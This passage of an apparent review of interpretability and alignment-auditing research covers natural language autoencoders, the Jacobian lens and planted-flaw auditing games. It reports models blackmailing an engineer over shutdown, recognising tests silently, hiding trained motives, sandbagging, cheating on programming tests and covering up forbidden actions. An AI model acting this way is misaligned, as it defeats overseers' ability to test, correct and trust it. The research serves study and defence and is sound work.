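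Failure was easier to predict than success. The model almost always answered wrong when a problem barely engaged the numeral circuit. It was more likely to be right when the problem engaged the circuit strongly, but it still often failed, which makes sense because it also has to read the number words correctly and produce the right output. Part of the asymmetry may reflect how hard the problems were. For the median model in Italian, always predicting failure would have been correct 93 percent of the time.

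De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which algorithm the shared neurons carry out, or why overlap correlates with accuracy. Two versions of a task could share neurons that implement a poor method, in which case more overlap might predict the same mistakes on both versions.

Some mechanisms extend to words a model has only just learned. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two vision-language models a pair of invented nouns, one singular and one plural. The captions were the same for both nouns, so only the number of creatures in the pictures distinguished them. The models then mostly chose the right verb forms for the new nouns, and mechanisms that the researchers had located before the training handled them much like real nouns. The training changed only the numbers representing the new words, so the words had to fit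 the existing mechanisms. A model might not reuse its mechanisms as readily if the rest of it could also change during training.

### When a simplified account stops matching

Any readable account of a model omits details, and some that make no difference on familiar inputs may matter on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing simplified copies of models with the originals.

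The researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After `([`, for example, the right answer is `]`. To do this, the second attention layer looks for the most recent bracket that is still open. In the simplified copies, they kept only the main directions of variation in the numbers that determine that layer's attention scores. Interpretability researchers often make the same simplification to plot activations.

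A copy of the model with only four directions made the same prediction as the original on nearly all familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the copy often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. A copy with eight directions also failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right. Anyone who relied on these copies would have underestimated how well the model generalised.

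Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the bracket with the highest score. This copy matched the original on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original got about 75 percent right and the copy did slightly better, so using the copy to predict the original's accuracy would give a slight overestimate.

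Similar problems appeared in four-layer models trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code. The simplified copies matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head that seems to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in other languages. But there was no noticeable gap for Java programs with deeper nesting.

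This is probably because the main directions are the ones that vary most on familiar data, which aren't necessarily the ones that determine the answers in new cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly with only two directions kept, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

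Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time. They didn't test attribution graphs, but those also come from a substitute model that researchers prune before reading. A good match on the prompts under study can hide errors in either direction, so researchers should check a graph's account on new kinds of prompt before relying on it.

### A competition on olympiad problems

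Most of these studies used tasks simple enough for researchers to write down the right algorithm. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to make such forecasts for harder problems. The competition builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that attracted more than 4,000 teams in 2026.

Each case in the competition consists of a problem X, a model M that solves it correctly, and a type of alteration Δ. Entrants submit a program S that has to predict whether the model will still be right after the alteration:

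S(X, M, Δ) = 0 if M gets most of the altered versions wrong, and 1 otherwise

The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight models. Mathematicians wrote a general solution for each problem, which a program can use to generate new versions of it, much as the GSM-Symbolic templates do for school mathematics. In one problem, for example, the side lengths of a triangle can vary.

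The alterations include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, changing its setting, and adding typing errors or irrelevant facts. Experts also make changes that exploit mathematical conventions, and remove necessary information to test whether the model detects that the problem has no solution. In examples the organisers picked to show large drops, GPT-5.2 fell from 100 to 60 percent on a reworded problem, Qwen3-8B from 100 to 10 percent on one made unsolvable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60 to 30 percent on one with typing errors. All the figures are multiples of ten, so they may come from only about ten attempts each, in which case a fall from 60 to 30 could easily be chance.

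The organisers tested two simple methods on a sample of cases, using an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. A probe on the model's activations was right 58.37 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69.23 percent of the time. The margins of error were about 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so the probe may be no better than guessing, which would score 50 percent. As with the sums in words, a measure of uncertainty did at least as well as a more direct look at the activations.

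Counterfactual simulation would be hard to apply here because nobody has a tested account of how a model solves an olympiad problem. Entrants may use any signal, including the model's output probabilities, so a high score won't by itself show that understanding the mechanism helped. The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026 and hold a workshop later that month, but no final results appear to have come out by 5 December.

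## Translating internal states into words

Researchers have to know which internal step to check before they can predict a model's errors from its mechanism. Probes have a similar limitation. A probe for whether a text is in Spanish detects only that, and people who investigate odd behaviour often don't know what to look for.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined these cases with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. In one message that got a Russian answer, the first plausible cue for Russian was the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that someone had translated questions in the training data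 into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training examples of this kind.

A probe could have confirmed that the model represented the user as Russian, but only if someone had thought to test for it. Researchers have also trained models to answer questions about an activation. But a model asked "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" can guess a plausible answer from the question, whereas a model asked to describe the activation freely has no such cue.

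### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input and tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, the compressed version is a text of under 500 tokens. The method adds two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

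The training score measures how close the reconstruction comes to the original:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

score = 1 − error ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduced it to 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

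An ordinary language model has never received an activation as input, so at first the verbalizer wrote nonsense. To fix this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. They trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main stage of training made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions, and trained the reconstructor to recover activations more accurately from those descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer's output readable.

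### How a false description can score well

A description must contain information about the activation to score well. If it left out that a text was about medicine, the reconstructor would be unlikely to reproduce the part of the activation that represents medicine. A high score is therefore good evidence that the description captures something real about the activation.

But the score applies to the whole description, so a false sentence may not lower it and may even raise it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. The name would still point the reconstructor towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, deleting a true claim usually worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were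 true.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, for example one in which the order of the paragraphs carries information. The researchers reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly each time. So most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

Like a probe, a true description may report something the model doesn't use. Because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, it might also infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation rather than the whole text, but they call this speculation.

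The researchers got causal evidence by editing descriptions of activations. In one experiment, a line of code in Opus 4.6's instructions implied that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took descriptions of the activation at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at that position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which numbers to produce, so it probably changed how the model represented the rule. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

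Many specific claims in the descriptions are wrong. One description of the rabbit poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the score rose. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

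In one such check, testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

The accuracy figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. The error rate for claims about whether the model suspected a trick is unknown, because there is no record to check them against.

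The method also takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 5,000-token transcript would take 1.5 million tokens. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

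Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them, and auditors have also used them to find motives that researchers had planted in a model. One aim of the pre-release audits was to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

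To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of the model's responses and had a language model check the descriptions for signs of awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did.

| What the model was doing | Transcripts with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| A test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
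| SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude's website | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least in such text. The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 positions checked, out of several thousand, often didn't include the relevant passage.

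No one can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences could be noise. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a reading of 16 percent doesn't mean the model was 16 percent sure or that exactly 16 percent of its runs involved suspicion.

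If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its test results won't predict how it behaves in real use. The percentages don show that this happens. Some of the positive descriptions only noted a familiar format, such as "GPQA-style question", and recognising an exam question may not change the answer. To learn whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to remove it and see whether the model behaves differently.

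### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduces the Jacobian lens, a less compute-intensive tool that can both read concepts from activations and remove them. For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

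Suppose a researcher slightly raises one number in an activation. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and later ones. If raising the number by 0.001 raises a number in the final activation by 0.002, the rate of change is 2. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates. For a single prompt, it partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers average it over many positions in a thousand texts:

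J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), over all t and all t′ ≥ t

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers.

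The lists made sense from about a third of the way through the model to just before the end. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The part of the activations made up of such small combinations, which they call the J-space, accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activations.

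The paper's title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many otherwise separate processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Whether the model uses what the lens finds matters more for judging its reasoning.

### Replacing a silent step

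To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

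They tried this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as expected in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model does go from the animal to the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of "eight", so that the swap simply inserted a new answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

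Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a pattern for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

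The model can use one J-space representation for several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Some uses of the same information bypass the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed questions about a Spanish passage, it named the language as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

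### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the removal wouldn't simply block its answers.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and judge grammar about as well as before, but its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

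The Dallas experiment left open how much a model normally depends on a silent intermediate step. The ablation suggests that Sonnet 4.5 depends heavily on such steps for two-step questions. Removing ten directions at every position is a drastic change, but if it had caused general damage, the model would have done badly on the other tasks too.

Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The written steps probably held information that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. This supports the earlier argument that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve a problem without it.

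Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass it, as ordinary text continuation does, if training had reinforced the behaviour enough. A plan might also involve a concept with no single-token name. The lens gives only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of how the model relates them. The researchers therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour.

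### Removing the recognition of a test

In the blackmail test, the lens gave "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

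The model still refused in the large majority of runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Most of its good behaviour evidently didn't depend on recognising the test, but some of it may have. An auditor who saw only the 180 clean runs would have missed that possibility.

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the work, and one of them, Neel Nanda, questions this experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He says removing the directions may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which influence everything the model writes after them. If so, the result might have little to do with silent recognition.

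Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model had never attempted blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate in those runs had been 7 percent, as it was after the ablation, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about 2 percent. This assumes the runs were independent and otherwise similar, which may not be true.

### Training a model to state its principles

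If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might write, changing what it would write if interrupted should change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted tasks at random points and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" In one task, the model had just disabled a form's save function to silence a failing test.

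Researchers gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had it write a reflection on the situation. They then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The training included no examples of better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

Two benchmarks measured the effect without prompting the model to reflect. In the first, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had invented a software bug. In the second, it played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model graded the answers from 0 (openly admitting or disclosing the deception) to 1 (actively deceiving). After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the J-space, so the researchers also removed these words from both versions of the model.

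| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the invented bugs, removing the words undid nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. This is good evidence that the training worked through these representations. For the hidden instructions, the removal also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may come from the removal itself.

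Nanda likes the training method but thinks it does little to support the paper's main claims, because several theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

### Repeating the work on another model

Nanda and two students built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. They used only 25 short texts because Anthropic's tests had shown that ten work almost as well as a thousand. Nanda says he replicated the core claims and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, but the detailed results were mixed.

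Swapping a concept in Qwen weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction. The boundaries between early, middle and late layers were less clear than in Claude. The tests with other languages and misspelled words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental errors or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The two-step questions didn't give the evidence in Qwen that they had given in Claude, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne", a model could combine a general representation of Frenchness with one for capital cities and arrive at Paris without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" would then work only because "France" and "Paris" overlap. He thinks the difference in depth makes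 this explanation unlikely for Claude.

Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to give many false positives. He was impressed by a case from an audit of Opus 4.5, in which the model received fabricated search results and ignored them in its answer. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had represented the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation himself. Confirming an explanation is harder, and he would like to see data on how often the lens is wrong.

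Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by sorting the activations at each layer into groups and computing a separate Jacobian for each group. They combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The new version finds intermediate steps more reliably and is just as easy to apply.

### Full explanations or useful tools

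Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms, and the Jacobian lens mostly finds variables. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. But it didn't show how the model added or multiplied, which researchers would need to know to judge whether the model's method would work for much larger numbers.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning away from full explanations and would judge its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described an example that had influenced him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment at all in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that they were tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers could investigate this without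 a complete account of the model.

In December 2026, Lindsey gave similar reasons for the change at Anthropic. His team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. He writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

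Some researchers think the field gave up on full explanations too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The main early example was the image classifier InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

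He also reports, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, they could study a network directly instead of training a second model to untangle it, and AI agents could run many of the experiments. The hypothesis fits the earlier finding that about 200 of a language model's own neurons can account for how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. But an explanation has to cover how neurons work together to produce an answer, as well as what each one responds to.

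The best reason to keep trying is that partial tools, like attribution graphs, are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. To rule out a bad reason, researchers would have to account for everything in the model that could affect its answer, as the proofs about tiny transformers did.

Nobody knows whether that is possible for a large model, and developers are releasing new ones in the meantime. Putting most of the effort into partial tools is therefore reasonable, as long as people don't treat a tool's failure to find problems as proof of safety. Lindsey's team still plans some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

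## Models trained on purpose to have an unintended motive or habit

When a tool suggests that a commercial model suspects it is being tested or is trying to please its user, researchers have no known answer to check this against. So they train a flaw into a model on purpose and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. They can then check whether evidence from inside the model reveals the flaw, explains it or helps to remove it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

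### A motive behind dozens of habits

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to have a motive involving reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model should score answers as people would, but some of its scores are wrong, and a language model can learn to exploit these errors.

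Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the design in 2026, describe how to plant the motive. Researchers first train the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The researchers then train the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it is doing so.

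An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe has found a habit, but finding the motive means discovering that the model does this because it has learned that reward models favour chocolate. Only the motive gives the auditor a reason to expect the five biases that the training left out. *Introspection Adapters*, a 2026 paper on making models report what they have learned, studied an open copy of the model and found a behaviour that the training never directly taught.

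*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its motive, and three found it. Anthropic says that interpretability tools helped auditors in its earlier games trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data responsible. This may not work for a real flaw, which could come from extremely rare data or from no specific data at all.

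Asking a model about its behaviour and motives is not enough to reveal them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the open copy's output acknowledged exploiting reward models 0 percent of the time in a simple baseline test. *Introspection Adapters* got better results with a small add-on trained to make models report their learned behaviours. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, but never the motive that connected them.

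### Finding the motive without the training data

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent found the motive 13 percent of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers also used this game to develop them.

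The 2026 game used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same motive. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the original experiment. Agents that could use a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

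In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of the model's activations from throughout the answer. Some descriptions referred to the habit as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits. The descriptions helped agents explain the habits they had found, but didn't significantly help them find more.

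The researchers trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents. However, it started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained some information about the fictional study. A developer could also start from a copy of the model in a real audit. A bigger advantage was that the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to examine. Nobody would know this in advance in a real audit. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often produced text about specific biases but never about reward models.

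### What a success rate of 12 to 15 percent is worth

This success rate is useful for generating leads. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one correct report. At 3 percent, the chance would be 46 percent. But in a real audit nobody checks the reports against a known answer, so at the 12 percent rate someone would have to recognise the two or three correct reports among the 20.

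The runs are also unlikely to be independent, because the same clue can mislead every agent. If each run had a 13 percent chance of being correct, at least one of four independent runs would be correct 43 percent of the time. Anthropic needed "many" runs to reach 42 percent, which suggests that the agents made similar mistakes or that pooling missed some correct answers.

A failed attempt to find a hidden motive is very weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has one. If an audit finds real motives 15 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't there, finding nothing should lower the developer's estimate only to 46 percent. The published success rates all come from models with a planted motive, so they don't show how often auditors would report one in a normal model.

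### Fourteen flaws and thirteen sets of tools

Testing tools on one planted motive doesn't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 flaws among them. The flaws include subtly favouring Russia's interests and giving in to users who are wrong. The researchers planted each flaw by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

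An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results. In the three most successful methods, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts.

| What the agent could do besides hold a conversation | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
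| Nothing else | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer for it | No | 51.6% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Pushing the model towards honesty made it confess to flaws it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Other internal tools did better, but mostly on the easiest models, which had learned their flaw from documents and been trained less strongly against confessing. On those models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, agents with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only talk to the model.

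One model was sceptical of AI regulation. Conversation alone revealed this in 1 of 16 attempts, and a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the methods in the table that don't look inside the model succeeded 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped find this flaw. The agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts when it had the model write messages as a user, because the model then wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

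These results are disappointing for interpretability, though the agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue. Still, it is reasonable to expect methods that use a model's internals to beat clever prompting. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, made this a condition of its 2026 call for proposals on detecting deception.

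### Concealment and false alarms

Every model in the games described so far had a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models without one. A model that sandbags does worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify those two.

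The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. Probes for deception gave better evidence than the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms over harmless quirks that the first team had planted. In a second round, when the auditors could train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

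Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Auditors did much better when the models were not trained to hide their sabotage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and accused neither of two normal models. Each of these experiments covers only a handful of models, but together they suggest that concealment makes auditing much harder.

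### Bad code and bad advice

Training a model to have a narrow flaw sometimes gives it a much broader one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to write code with security holes. Their work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this broader effect emergent misalignment.

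The effect depended on the apparent reason for the bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't occur when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. A model can learn to write the same faulty program either way, but writing it for a security class suggests a different motive from giving it to a user who doesn't know it's faulty.

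*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any bad examples. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so the researchers suspect that the training strengthened something the model had already learned.

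### Turning a persona up and down

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused harmful answers, and subtracted features from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether the harmful answers stopped. They limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent.

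The researchers call the most effective of the ten strongest features the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), especially ones that tell the model to play a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

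The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model reproduce the examples. Such characters also do other harmful things, so the model starts doing those too.

The experiments support this account well, because the researchers could both produce and suppress the behaviour. How the features work together is less clear. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

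In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found a similar mechanism in four open models. Strengthening one feature could make normal models give harmful answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting single features could return misaligned models to nearly normal rates. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that affected misalignment, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

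### Did the features give early warning?

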